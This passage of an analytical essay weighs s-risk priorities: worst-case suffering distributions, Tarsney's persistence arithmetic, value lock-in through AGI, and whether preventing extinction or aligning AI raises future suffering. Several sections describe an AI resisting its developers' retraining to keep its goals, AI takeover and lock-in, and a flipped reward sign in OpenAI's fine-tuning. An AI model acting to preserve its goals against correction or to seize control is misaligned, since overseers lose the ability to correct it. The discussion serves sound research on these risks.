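If the extreme future has a probability of 0.01%, cutting that risk by a tenth saves only 0.01 units, and abolishing all suffering in the mildest futures would do about 90 times as much good. This comparison is a little unfair to the worst-case focus, though, because abolishing all that suffering is surely harder than cutting an extreme risk by a tenth. Removing only a tenth of the suffering in the mildest futures would save 0.09 units. At a probability of 1%, the extreme future would then still be the better target unless cutting its risk by a tenth were more than eleven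 times as hard.

Baumann tests the premise in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021). He proposes several precise versions of it: that the worst 1% of outcomes account for more than half of expected suffering, that the worst 5% account for more than 80%, or that the Gini coefficient is at least 0.75, compared with estimates of 0.61 to 0.68 for global income. The example above meets all three criteria if the extreme future has a 1% chance, but none if the chance is 0.1% or 0.01%.

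He thinks it plausible to model future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how much the powerful cooperate and what they value. Multiplying such factors gives a log-normal distribution, in which most outcomes are fairly low and a few are very high. The parameter σ sets its spread, and its Gini coefficient is erf(σ/2), where erf is the error function. The coefficient is 0.52 when σ is 1 and 0.84 when σ is 2.

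A σ of 2 passes the Gini test comfortably, but the worst 1% of futures would account for only about 37% of expected suffering, and the worst 5% for about 64%. For the worst 1% to account for half, σ has to be about 2.3, so that a future one standard deviation worse than the median contains ten times as much suffering. Nobody has data from which to estimate σ for the long-term future, so we can use the model to work out what the premise requires, but not whether it is true.

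Baumann compares future suffering with other bad things. War deaths appear to follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few wars account for a very large share of the deaths, and models of natural disasters often have similarly heavy tails. Yet people rarely prepare for the most extreme disasters imaginable, such as an earthquake that kills half the population. Police forces spend much of their resources on the worst crimes, but far from all. He concludes that common sense moderately supports concentrating on worst cases, and he finds no strong reason to think future suffering is very different. He recommends spending a significant fraction of resources on worst cases and the rest on other outcomes.

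Even a very unequal distribution doesn't show where to intervene. Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* points out that such a distribution need not mean that one or a few sources account for most expected suffering. Suppose the extreme 1% of futures in the example comes in 100 equally likely forms. Preventing one form would save about 0.1 units, while a general measure that cut all of them by a tenth would save about 1 unit. Baumann allows for this. Someone can accept that worst cases dominate and still prefer measures that help in many scenarios, because betting on particular scenarios leaves out the ones nobody has thought of.

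The strongest challenge to the premise is that the worst outcomes may also be the hardest to prevent. Baumann suggests that some scenarios may contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent. A society might already have dealt with most of its preventable suffering, leaving the kinds that nobody can influence. Someone using the calculation could then be right about where the suffering is and still direct effort to the wrong place.

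### Would people remove ordinary suffering anyway?

DiGiovanni also argues for focusing on preventing the worst cases because future people may abolish today's kinds of suffering without our help. Human health and life satisfaction have improved, moral concern has widened to more kinds of beings, and cultivated meat may end the demand for animal products. If no s-risk occurs, people will probably be willing and able to cure congenital diseases and end poverty, so working on these problems now is less urgent than preventing an irreversible catastrophe.

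Richer, kinder and more capable descendants would also be better able to prevent s-risks, so these trends should make s-risks less likely. The argument therefore needs a reason why progress would remove ordinary suffering but not s-risks. The usual reason given is lock-in, in which a society fixes bad values or rulers in place and can no longer correct them.

Progress also might not benefit animals. DiGiovanni doubts that future agents would help wild animals, on Earth or elsewhere, unless people advocate for it soon. Without that help, even the mildest futures would contain a great deal of suffering, which people might reduce by acting now.

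### How probable are the extreme futures?

Baumann lists as a common argument for optimism that many people try to do good and hardly anyone, apart from malevolent actors, sets out to do harm. DiGiovanni adds that nobody has direct empirical evidence of s-risks. 80,000 Hours focuses on extinction partly because it guesses that s-risks are comparatively unlikely.

The absence of past examples is weak evidence, because s-risks mostly depend on technologies that nobody has built. The observation about motives is stronger, but it applies mainly to deliberate cruelty, and factory farming did not require that. Baumann calls the growth of factory farming a blueprint for future catastrophes involving artificial minds, and notes that this growth remains a bad sign even if cultivated meat makes factory farming obsolete within a century.

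As a precedent, factory farming shows convincingly that indifference combined with new technology can cause suffering on a huge scale. It is less convincing as evidence that a single cause dominates because, as Baumann observes, industrial fishing, insect farming and accidental harm to wild animals might rival it. It also does not suggest that such outcomes are easy to prevent, since factory farming grew for decades in countries where most people would say they oppose cruelty to animals.

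In *Review of the book*, a 2023 review of *Avoiding the Worst*, Rozas reports that Baumann puts the probability of s-risks at no lower than 0.1%. At 0.1%, the middle column of the table, cutting the extreme risk by a tenth prevents about as much suffering as removing a tenth of the suffering in the mildest futures, so focusing on the worst case has no clear advantage. But the extreme future's 1,000 units were invented, and Baumann thinks a future catastrophe would very likely exceed anything seen so far by many orders of magnitude, even if people never leave Earth. If the extreme future contained a million units, it would account for 98% of expected suffering even at a probability of 0.01%.

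Expected-value reasoning therefore makes preventing an outcome the top priority if the outcome is assumed to be bad enough, however improbable it is. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and Rozas objects to it. He says Baumann overlooks the problem, but concedes that nobody has a good alternative to expected value that avoids it. Two years before the book, however, Baumann had warned that there is a fine line between taking expected values seriously and Pascalian reasoning, and he endorsed only a moderate focus on worst cases.

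A probability of one in a thousand is not small enough by itself to make acting on it fanatical, but nobody can say with any confidence whether the true figure is one in a hundred or one in a million. Rozas suggests working on s-risks that are less severe but more likely. That makes the conclusion depend less on extreme numbers, though it also weakens the claim that a few worst cases deserve most of the attention.

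### How the search for worst cases can mislead

Gloor, who helped start research on s-risks, has warned about how it chose its problems. Researchers usually begin with a problem and ask how to fix it, but those working on s-risks began by asking what would be overwhelmingly bad if it happened, then looked for the most likely and most severe ways it could happen.

Choosing the worst scenario by comparing uncertain estimates invites a winner's curse, because the highest estimate tends to owe its place partly to error. Suppose researchers compare ten scenarios that all carry the same expected suffering, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the researchers will pick a scenario whose importance they overstate tenfold. Confirmation bias can then increase the error, because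 the researchers spend their time looking for, and finding, reasons why their chosen scenario might happen and might be severe.

Intuition can also bias people against working on worst cases. Baumann describes proportion dominance, the feeling that helping 10 out of 10 individuals matters more than helping 10 out of 100. It can make reducing suffering from 10 units to zero seem more worthwhile than reducing it from 100 units to 90, although both remove 10 units. But an illusion of control may lead researchers to overestimate their influence on the distant future. Nobody knows how these biases balance out, so they don't justify adjusting the estimates in whichever direction one prefers.

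Gloor also objects, as Daniel did, that choosing problems by how bad they would be ignores tractability. Baumann likewise sees as much reason to focus on tractable scenarios as on those with a lot of suffering. Ideally, researchers would estimate how much an intervention reduces suffering in every scenario, weight each estimate by the scenario's probability, and add up the results, but he thinks this is often infeasible.

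Gloor says that reducing s-risks from AI requires foreseeing features of a drastically changed world, and that research on forecasting offers very little support for predictions that distant and detailed. He still thinks the work can be tractable. He proposes shaping the goals of influential AI systems. Agents tend to keep pursuing their goals in many different circumstances, so this would reduce the need to predict those circumstances in detail.

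## Does shaping early AI systems give lasting influence?

Unforeseen wars, elections and inventions may undo whatever people change today to improve the distant future. Gloor's proposal to shape the goals of influential AI systems addresses this problem, because a system that kept the same goals through such events would continue to act on its makers' early choices.

DiGiovanni argues along these lines. With a few links filled in, the argument runs as follows.

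1. Advanced AI may arrive within a few decades, so people alive now could influence the first systems of that kind.
2. Those who build such a system affect the goals and dispositions it starts with.
3. An agent that can protect its goals tends to do so.
4. The first system able to beat its rivals and keep humans from interfering with its goals could therefore put the world into a persistent state, a condition that lasts for a very long time once the world has entered it.
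5. Someone who influences that system's goals can thus influence the distant future without predicting the centuries in between.

DiGiovanni offers this as a reply to cluelessness, the worry that nobody can judge, even roughly, whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad. If the world is about to settle into one of several persistent states, people only have to work out which near-term events push it towards each one. He concedes it may still be very hard to tell which states are more prone to s-risks, or to stop a gradual drift into a bad one.

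AI seems more likely than most technologies to start such a state. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) bases its case partly on the idea that smarter-than-human AI would plausibly also be better than humans at preserving itself and its goals.

Gloor's version relies on agents' tendency to stick to their goals, which makes their aims easier to predict than the events around them. A traveller determined to reach Rome will go around a flooded road, so we can guess where she will end up without knowing which roads will flood. Gloor would therefore try to prevent the creation of powerful AI systems that have malevolent motives, or so little to lose that they bargain recklessly. He would also try to make early AI systems more alike and better at coordinating.

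This makes an AI's aims more predictable, but their consequences may remain unclear. We could know that a system will always seek more computation without knowing whether its computations will involve suffering. Gloor accepts that people would need to know which features of an AI reliably go with more or less suffering later on, and he thinks this is still very uncertain.

### The arithmetic of persistence

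Suppose an intervention lowers the chance that a bad state begins by one in a million (an invented figure), and that the state, once begun, ends with probability r each year. The state lasts 1/r years on average, so the intervention reduces the expected time spent in it by one millionth of 1/r years.

| Chance that the state ends each year (r) | Average duration | Expected time avoided |
|---|---|---|
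| 1% | 100 years | 0.0001 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.001 years |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.01 years |
| One in a million | 1 million years | 1 year |

The top row comes to about 53 minutes and the bottom row to a full year, although the intervention is equally effective in both.

The table assumes that a world which avoids the bad state now will never fall into it later. If it instead has a 1% chance of doing so each year, the effect of the intervention fades at a yearly rate of r + 1%, and the time avoided is one millionth divided by that rate. Even if the bad state would last a million years on average, the result is about 0.0001 years, the same as for a state that lasts a century under the table's assumption. Preventing the first AI with cruel goals therefore achieves little if another is likely to follow within a hundred years.

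Nobody knows r, and the estimate of the time avoided depends on how one averages over that uncertainty. Suppose there is a 99% chance that r is 1% and a 1% chance that it is one in a million, and assume again that the world never falls into the bad state later. The average rate is about 1%, which suggests a duration of about a century. But the expected time avoided is the average duration, which is about 10,100 years, and 10,000 of those years come from the 1% chance that r is one in a million.

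### Tarsney's model

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses the same kind of calculation to test whether effects on the far future should dominate our choices today. The challenge is that, as we look further ahead, our ability to influence the future predictably may shrink faster than the future's importance grows. Tarsney cites research that found that experts on politics and economics often predict little better than chance, and that forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. He also finds it hard to think of anyone who successfully predicted the future even centuries ahead.

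According to Tarsney, an attempt to make a persistent difference requires a target state that is much better than the state the world would otherwise be in, and some way of making it more likely. Both states must also last. He thinks the most plausible reason for such attempts to disappoint is that one of the states does not persist. Some differences do last without benefiting anyone. For example, a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground may still be there in a million years.

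In Tarsney's main example, a philanthropist can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries, which yields 10,000 years of healthy life, or on research into existential risk, which slightly raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. After that, the benefit of the research continues until a nullifying event, which makes it irrelevant whether civilisation had survived until then. A self-destructive war could end the civilisation that the money helped to save, or, if civilisation had died out, a new intelligent species could evolve and build another. Tarsney's r is the combined annual rate of both kinds of event, so it already includes the second rate added above.

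If humanity stays on Earth, the expected benefit is

p × v × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

where p is the change in the probability of survival, v is the value of civilisation per year, and T is the 500 million years for which Tarsney assumes Earth stays habitable. Unless r is tiny, the bracket is close to 1 and the formula reduces to p × v / r.

Tarsney uses a deliberately pessimistic p. He assumes that all of humanity's work over the next thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, then takes the share of that work that $1 million would buy. This gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion. At that p, research is better than public health only if r is below about one in 83 million per year. He thinks an Earth-bound civilisation would have trouble staying under that limit. If p were one in ten billion and civilisation were worth a hundred times as much per year as it is today,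 research would be better than public health at any r below about 0.6% per year.

In a second model, humanity settles space at a tenth of the speed of light, and the limit is more lenient, at one in 7,400. The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, and adding up t³ discounted at rate r gives 6/r⁴. So over much of the range, cutting r tenfold makes the benefit ten thousand times larger, whereas raising p tenfold makes it only ten times larger. A harmful state that spread through space would grow in the same way, so how long early influence lasts matters even more in that case.

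The limits don't carry over to s-risks, because Tarsney calculated them for extinction. His estimate of p is still a reason for caution about the one-in-a-million figure in the table above, which is 50 million times larger. If $1 million changed the probability of a million-year bad state by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the expected reduction in time spent in that state would be less than a second. But Tarsney's p is a lower bound, and he mentions another estimate of how far spending can reduce extinction risk, which implies a p of at least one in ten million.

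Allowing for uncertainty helps the longtermist's case, but makes it rely on tiny chances of enormous stakes, which Rozas objected to. Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of the paper gives an example. Suppose we assign a probability of one in a thousand to the model of space settlement and, within it, one in a thousand to an r of one in a million or lower. Suppose we also give a one-in-a-million chance to a future where each star supports 10²⁵ lives. The research is then worth over 100 billion times as much as the public health programme. If the two assumptions within the model are independent, the probability that the model and both assumptions hold is one in a trillion.

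The argument about early AI could avoid that objection if it gave good grounds for a much higher probability of very long persistence. Acting on a 10% chance that AI will make some states last for a million years wouldn't be fanatical. Whether the argument avoids the objection therefore depends largely on how well the evidence supports each step.

### Would an AI system keep its goals?

An agent has a reason to preserve its goals because it judges every plan by the goals it has now, including plans to change them. For example, an AI that wants to run as many simulations as possible might learn that its developers intend to make it care about the beings inside them. That change would lead to fewer simulations, so the AI would have a reason to prevent it, whether or not it feared for its own survival.

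DiGiovanni says this holds only if the system is an agent with terminal goals, which it pursues for their own sake, and is technically capable of keeping those goals stable. Existing systems may meet neither condition. An assistant that does whatever its current user asks may have no long-term goal that further training could frustrate. Philosophers also dispute the broader thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as power.

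Even an AI system that would eventually defend its goals can't do so at first. Until it can, developers will retrain it and build successors. A disposition instilled today must survive this retraining and replacement before the AI's own incentives can protect it.

Emergent misalignment gives some reason to doubt that early shaping lasts, because it shows that later training can overturn good dispositions even when that training targets something much narrower. The remedy that CLR and Anthropic worked on may limit the damage, but somebody has to apply it whenever the problem might arise.

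This is evidence that early shaping won't last by itself. It is weaker evidence about advanced systems, because a model that doesn't understand its own training can't resist it. The same malleability could also let developers remove harmful dispositions. A more direct test would train a model not to retaliate, put it through the rest of normal development, and then check whether it or its successor still refrains when provoked. Passing would show that the disposition had survived ordinary training, but not that a powerful system would act to preserve it.

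An invented example shows how much survival matters. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of changing a disposition in an early system, and the change has a 20% chance of surviving into later generations. The developer's line of systems has a 5% chance of becoming dominant, and if it does, the disposition has a 1% chance of deciding whether the bad state arises. Multiplying these probabilities gives one in a million, the figure in the table. If the chance of survival were only 2%, the project's influence would fall tenfold, however long the bad state lasted.

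Goal preservation would make early mistakes last as well as early influence, because a system's makers can no longer correct its goals once it can defend them.

### What could hold a society in place?

Holden Karnofsky, a supporter of the case, has acknowledged that lock-in, the entry into a persistent state, is a weak point in it. He had argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his own treatment of that idea "pretty hand-wavy". At the time, he could cite only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

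Riedel later wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly everything a person can). William MacAskill builds on their work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, a feature of society locks in when people were notably unsure how it would turn out in the long run and far fewer outcomes then remain likely. The feature may still change. For example, if one country became dominant after developing superintelligence, its government might be very different a thousand years later, but its victory could still have decided a great deal.

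Their central example is a dominant power that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. As MacAskill recounts it, that power would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then give the AGI enough power to do so, for example through police and military robots that obey the constitution. Copies of the AGI in many places would protect against accident or attack. Anyone who suspected that the working copies had drifted could load the original and compare, much as if Americans could ask James Madison what he had meant.

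In this scheme, people use the AGI to protect their own goals, so lock-in would not depend on an AI spontaneously protecting its own. But the dominant power would have to solve alignment first. Comparison with the original also may not settle new questions. An AGI from 2040 might faithfully remember what the constitution meant then and still have no good answer when people a thousand years later ask whether the constitution protects some new kind of mind.

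Almost nothing in history has lasted in this way. MacAskill takes this objection seriously, but answers that AI could remove some of the causes of change. Rulers die, and they can't choose exactly what their successors will value. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Future leaders might also design citizens who approve of the regime, so they wouldn't need to suppress them. New inventions often upset the balance of power, but this will happen much less once a society has discovered nearly everything it can.

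MacAskill also argues that a regime doesn't need a plan for permanence from the start. Leaders who are secure for 10 years can use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each stage has a 90% chance of success (an invented figure). The chance of completing ten stages, which would take 10,230 years, is 35%. The annual risk of collapse roughly halves from one stage to the next, whereas it stays constant in the simple calculation and Tarsney's basic models. With these numbers the average duration is infinite, because each stage is twice as long as the one before and nearly as likely to be completed. But if the chance per stage were 40%, the average would be only 20 years.

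MacAskill estimates that events this century will settle about a third of what is now open about how good or bad the long-term future will be, measured as expected variance in its value. He attributes most of that reduction in variance to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. The figure is his judgement, and he says he is not confident that the events he describes will occur. He lists mechanisms that could keep a society from changing, but nobody has yet seen any of them do so.

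Lasting influence also may not be good. MacAskill expects global dictators to be more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and to do things like torturing enemies for entertainment. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, agree that values could lock in, but doubt that concern for the long-term future will be among them as long as people remain partial to themselves and those close to them. They add that harming is easier than benefiting, which makes harmful accidents and side effects more likely than helpful ones. If they are right, the values most likely to last are those that allow incidental s-risks.

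MacAskill also cautions in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that the actions he suggests are only potential ones and that nobody has vetted them in depth.

### Would one system or power prevail?

The economist Robin Hanson objects, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that permanent lock-in requires a single power with stable values to take over and impose its will everywhere. He thinks only one scenario comes close, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it outstrips everyone else, and he has long been sceptical of it. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation would meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

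The point about aliens only slightly weakens the argument, because influence can be enormous without lasting forever. In the simple calculation, lowering the chance of a billion-year bad state by one in a million still prevents an expected thousand years of it.

The doubt about a takeover is more serious, because the early-leverage argument is strongest when one system takes over. MacAskill replies that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, could turn a small lead into a decisive one. He also thinks lock-in is possible without a single winner. Two countries could agree on a treaty and have AI systems on both sides enforce it, provided each could verify the true goals of the other's systems. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely.

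But the case for shaping any particular system is weaker in a world with several lasting powers. If ten AI systems share control and an intervention removes vengefulness from one, nine may still retaliate. This is presumably why Gloor wants early systems to be more alike, so that a good design would reach most of them. The risk is that a mistake in the shared design would also affect most of them.

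The alternative is to influence human values and institutions rather than AI. Gloor accepts that these may be easier to affect, but says the effect will last only if people stay in control of the future. If he is right, the success of people who advocate better values also depends on how the transition to advanced AI goes, even if they never work on AI.

### How soon, and is there time to learn?

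Forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) still differ by more than a decade. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 as the expected date for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), reported a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80%.

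The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. The institute's demanding definition requires AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The later dates therefore deserve some scepticism, but neither forecast is reliable enough to plan around by itself.

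A shorter forecast makes the work more urgent but leaves less time to find out what the work should be. From October 2026, the Metaculus date is six years away and the experts' median is about 24 years away. If developers make an equal share of the choices that matter in each remaining year, waiting one year gives up about 17% of the opportunity on the short forecast and about 4% on the long one. If researchers need eight years to learn which dispositions matter and two more to persuade developers to act on their findings, they would finish in 2036, well before 2050 but four years too late for 2032.

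The point of no return could come before general AI arrives, though, or long after. MacAskill thinks it could come earlier, if some group is already securing its position. Magnus Vinding, who writes on reducing suffering, argues in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that AI could come to dominate gradually, over many decades or even centuries. He adds that values could also lock in during slow growth, so scenarios of rapid change don't necessarily have higher stakes. If he is right about gradual change, people who focus on the first general systems may be shaping machines that have little effect on the eventual outcome. Vinding had already answered CLR's essay paragraph by paragraph in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

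Gloor concedes that it may be too early to know what to shape. He points out that it was hard to do valuable alignment work before it was clear that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could lead fairly directly to human-level AI. Safeguards specific to s-risks might likewise have to wait until researchers understand the relevant systems well enough. In the meantime, he wants people who understand those systems to keep looking for chances to act. This leaves open whether waiting and learning is the better use of resources, but it means that early influence could be large even if no one can use it yet.

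Short timelines ease that problem in one respect. If general AI arrives around 2032, the first such systems will probably resemble today's language models, and researchers can learn something about them by experimenting on today's models. If it arrives in 2050, researchers have far longer to learn, but much of what they learn in the next few years may concern designs that developers have abandoned by then.

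## Could preventing extinction or aligning AI increase suffering?

Preventing human extinction and aligning AI are two of the best-known ways of trying to improve the long-term future, but either might accidentally increase the suffering in it. The two need to be considered separately because preventing extinction mainly affects whether there will be a large future, while alignment affects who or what controls it.

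### More tickets in the lottery

In a 2016 article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A tiny share of the tickets win a utopia by almost anyone's standards. Others win vast happiness along with some serious suffering, and the bad ones bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. Preventing extinction buys more tickets but often does little to change the futures they represent. Pettigrew (2022) similarly argues in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that people who work towards a long and happy future may make it long but not happy, so their efforts also raise the chance of a long and miserable one.

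Reducing extinction risk increases expected suffering, at least if the alternative is an empty universe. Whether it is still worthwhile depends on how much happiness a person thinks it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering, which Althaus and Gloor call the person's normative exchange rate. By their values, reducing extinction risk is good only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than that rate.

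Suppose there are 100 equally likely tickets (numbers in this section are invented unless a source is given). One holds 10,000 units of happiness and no suffering, 89 hold 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and ten hold 500 units of suffering and no happiness. The average ticket has 189 units of happiness and 59 of suffering, a ratio of about 3. Someone who thinks one unit of happiness makes up for one of suffering should want more tickets, while someone who requires ten should not. But if the ten terrible tickets were replaced with ones like the 89, the ratio would rise to about 20 and both people would want more tickets. Althaus and Gloor therefore advise people with suffering-focused values to work on removing the terrible tickets. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would not consider any ratio high enough.

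Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, plausibly quite a bit more. They report that some notable effective altruists put the ratio at a million to one, but they consider this far too high given how little anyone knows.

### The case for survival

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, assessed whether work to prevent extinction is good in expectation. They began by extrapolating from the humans, farmed animals and wild animals alive today. Their model gave space settlement a positive value when they weighted each animal by its number of neurons, but a negative value when they used the square root of that number, which makes small wild animals count for more. Because the result depended on the choice of weighting, it was weak evidence either way, so they turned to what future agents are likely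 to want.

Future agents might value what we would value after careful reflection, things we are indifferent to, or exactly what we consider bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the last case is very unlikely, because there are far more ways to be indifferent to something than to want its opposite. An AI that cares only about paperclips, for example, doesn't particularly dislike flourishing lives. Agents who create minds for the sake of what those minds feel should therefore create bliss much more often than agony. Indifferent agents could still do great harm as a side effect, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that the deliberate good would plausibly outweigh it. They conclude that space settlement is bad in expectation only on views that give relatively strong priority to avoiding suffering and other bad things.

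This argument is about total value, so it could be right even if survival increases suffering. A future with a billion blissful minds and a million tormented ones contains far more suffering than no future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this and offer further arguments to people who care mainly about suffering. DiGiovanni disputes most of those arguments.

Human extinction might not reduce suffering, because another species might evolve on Earth and settle space, or aliens might take the region that humans would have settled. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect these civilisations to share fewer of our values than our own descendants would. DiGiovanni calculates that if others would settle the same region with probability p, and would cause x times as much suffering there as humans, extinction leads to more suffering only if p × x is greater than 1. If p is 20%, they would have to cause more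 than five times as much suffering. The threshold is actually slightly higher, because they would arrive later and reach fewer stars. Any value of x is a guess, since nobody has observed another civilisation.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also suggest that the universe may already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve. They give this a 20% probability and assume that altruistic agents would then devote a quarter of their resources to relieving it. They assume that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to deliberately harmful ones. DiGiovanni keeps the rest of the estimate but thinks this ratio should be at most 10 to 1, because well-meaning agents may value spreading life even when it brings suffering. The table gives suffering created and relieved as a percentage of what all these resources could create or relieve. The middle column shows the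 break-even point implied by Brauner and Grosse-Holz's formula.

| Altruistic to harmful spending | 40 to 1 | 21 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New suffering created | 2.5% | 4.8% | 10% |
| Existing suffering relieved | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their inputs wild guesses, and the available evidence isn't enough to distinguish a ratio of 40 to 1 from 10 to 1. A more basic flaw for this question is that the estimate counts new suffering only when agents create it on purpose, which leaves out incidental s-risks such as digital workers who suffer as they work. Including these risks would move the result towards DiGiovanni's conclusion.

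Helping wild animals on Earth is a more concrete reason for people who prioritise suffering to want humanity to survive, since only a technological species could do it. DiGiovanni considers this one of the best arguments for survival from such a view. But he points out that a one-in-a-million chance of spreading wildlife to a million planets like Earth adds one Earth's worth of wild animals in expectation, which would cancel the benefit of ending all wild animal suffering here. The calculation is valid, but it relies on a tiny chance of an enormous outcome, and Rozas criticised Baumann for this kind of reasoning.

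The remaining argument is that work against pandemics or nuclear war also prevents disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people without killing everyone. Survivors of such a disaster might develop worse values, or race to build AI in a hostile and impoverished world. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that the long-term benefit of preventing these lesser disasters is about half that of preventing extinction. DiGiovanni agrees that preventing the disasters most likely to damage global cooperation is promising, but adds that people who want more cooperation can promote it directly.

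The effect on suffering therefore depends partly on how people prevent extinction. Preventing a nuclear war preserves the present civilisation. A disaster shelter helps only after that civilisation has collapsed, and Althaus and Gloor worry that a rebuilt one might have worse values and more dangerous arms races. Someone who cares mainly about suffering could reasonably support arms control and oppose shelters, although both reduce extinction risk.

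Brauner and Grosse-Holz collected opinions from people with strongly suffering-focused views, who reached different conclusions. Gloor tentatively thought that the added risk from a larger future outweighed the gains in stability. Brian Tomasik, an early writer on astronomical suffering, had stopped supporting work on extinction risks other than those from AI. David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through technology, considered the answer far from obvious, since only humans or their successors could end suffering in the wild. In *Discussion Thread*, part of a 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant thought that avoiding extinction would be bad if humanity never improved morally and good otherwise.

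If only suffering counts, DiGiovanni seems to have the stronger argument, but not by enough to settle whether preventing extinction would increase or reduce suffering. None of this supports trying to cause extinction. DiGiovanni argues strongly against that because it would discredit efforts to reduce suffering, be uncooperative toward people with other values, and risk causing disasters that leave humanity alive but in a worse state. He concludes that people who doubt the value of preventing extinction should work on something else.

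### Could later generations decide?

Another argument for preventing extinction is that survival has option value, even for someone who expects the future to be bad. Extinction can't be reversed. If humanity survives, its descendants will know more about ethics and the universe, and can choose not to settle space if they conclude that it would do more harm than good.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies that the inhabitants of a terrible future are the least likely to be able or willing to stop it. If they could reflect carefully and act together on their conclusions, their world would probably not have become so terrible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same objection, although they favour preventing extinction. They illustrate it with made-up values for settling space, which vary with who controls the future and which moral view we would hold after reflection.

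| | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused view | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can choose not to settle space |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

They assign 50% odds to each question, so each cell has a 25% chance if the two are independent. The average value is then −3.75 without the option to stop and −1.25 with it. The option adds 2.5 units, all from the top right cell. The −100 does not change, because indifferent agents have no reason to stop.

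DiGiovanni describes two ways people could lose the option without dying out. AI systems could permanently take power from humans, or people could settle distant stars before thinking hard enough about what they wanted. The distances between settlements would then make it very difficult for them to coordinate. Both examples suggest that someone who values keeping options open should care about control over AI and the timing of space settlement, as well as survival.

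People might choose badly even if humans control the future. A commenter on the essay points out that humanity is not a single person who will later act on their own considered wishes. Many people might accept a serious risk of astronomical suffering in return for enormous benefits, or endorse extreme punishment for wrongdoers.

Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so. In a passage the essay quotes, he says that a thoughtful civilisation would have some suffering left to prevent, and might discover that failing to act causes more suffering than we now believe. This is fair, but such a civilisation would probably already have avoided the worst outcomes. Option value is therefore a stronger argument for survival in general than for the claim that survival reduces s-risks.

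### How alignment could help or harm

Extinction caused by AI differs from other kinds of extinction because the AI would remain and could settle space itself. Preventing it would therefore affect who settles space more than whether anyone does. For this reason, Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that work to prevent it is probably good even on the most sceptical moral view they consider. DiGiovanni is less sure, and very tentatively finds it plausible that an unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

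Alignment could reduce suffering by making it less likely that uncontrolled AI systems will run minds that suffer or fight one another. DiGiovanni adds that people would then be better able to decide how to settle space without creating new victims.

Aligning AI could also increase suffering. A sadistic ruler can do more harm with an AI that reliably obeys than with one that doesn't. An AI that adopts ordinary human values might spread life through the universe because people think life is good, but do little for the animals or digital minds that suffer as a result. Concern for others can also become a weakness in a conflict. Althaus and Gloor point out that a side without compassion could extort a compassionate one by threatening to create suffering.

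These dangers don't all come from the same kind of alignment. A malevolent ruler needs an obedient AI, while careless expansion and extortion are risks with an AI that has taken on human concerns. Gloor notes that using AI only for one crucial task in a restricted domain may carry quite different s-risks from trying to teach it human values. "Alignment" may therefore refer to several projects with different effects on suffering.

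### Near misses and the flipped sign

A near miss is an AI whose goals are close to the intended ones but wrong in a way that could produce great suffering. DiGiovanni explains why such an AI could be more dangerous than one whose goals are far off target. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with one of them would be unlikely to seek suffering for its own sake. An AI with almost the right values treats suffering as highly relevant to its decisions, so an error in how it uses that information could make it pursue the suffering its makers wanted it to prevent. An AI that cares about sentient minds but misunderstands happiness could also fill the universe with miserable minds.

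A small error of this kind happened at OpenAI. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model to write text that people rated highly, such as continuations with a positive tone. The training score had two parts, which in simplified form were

score = rating − penalty

where the penalty grew as the model's writing moved away from natural language. A bug then flipped the sign of the score. By itself, this would have given −rating + penalty and rewarded the model for strange text, so the output would probably have been gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, which gave

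score = −rating − penalty

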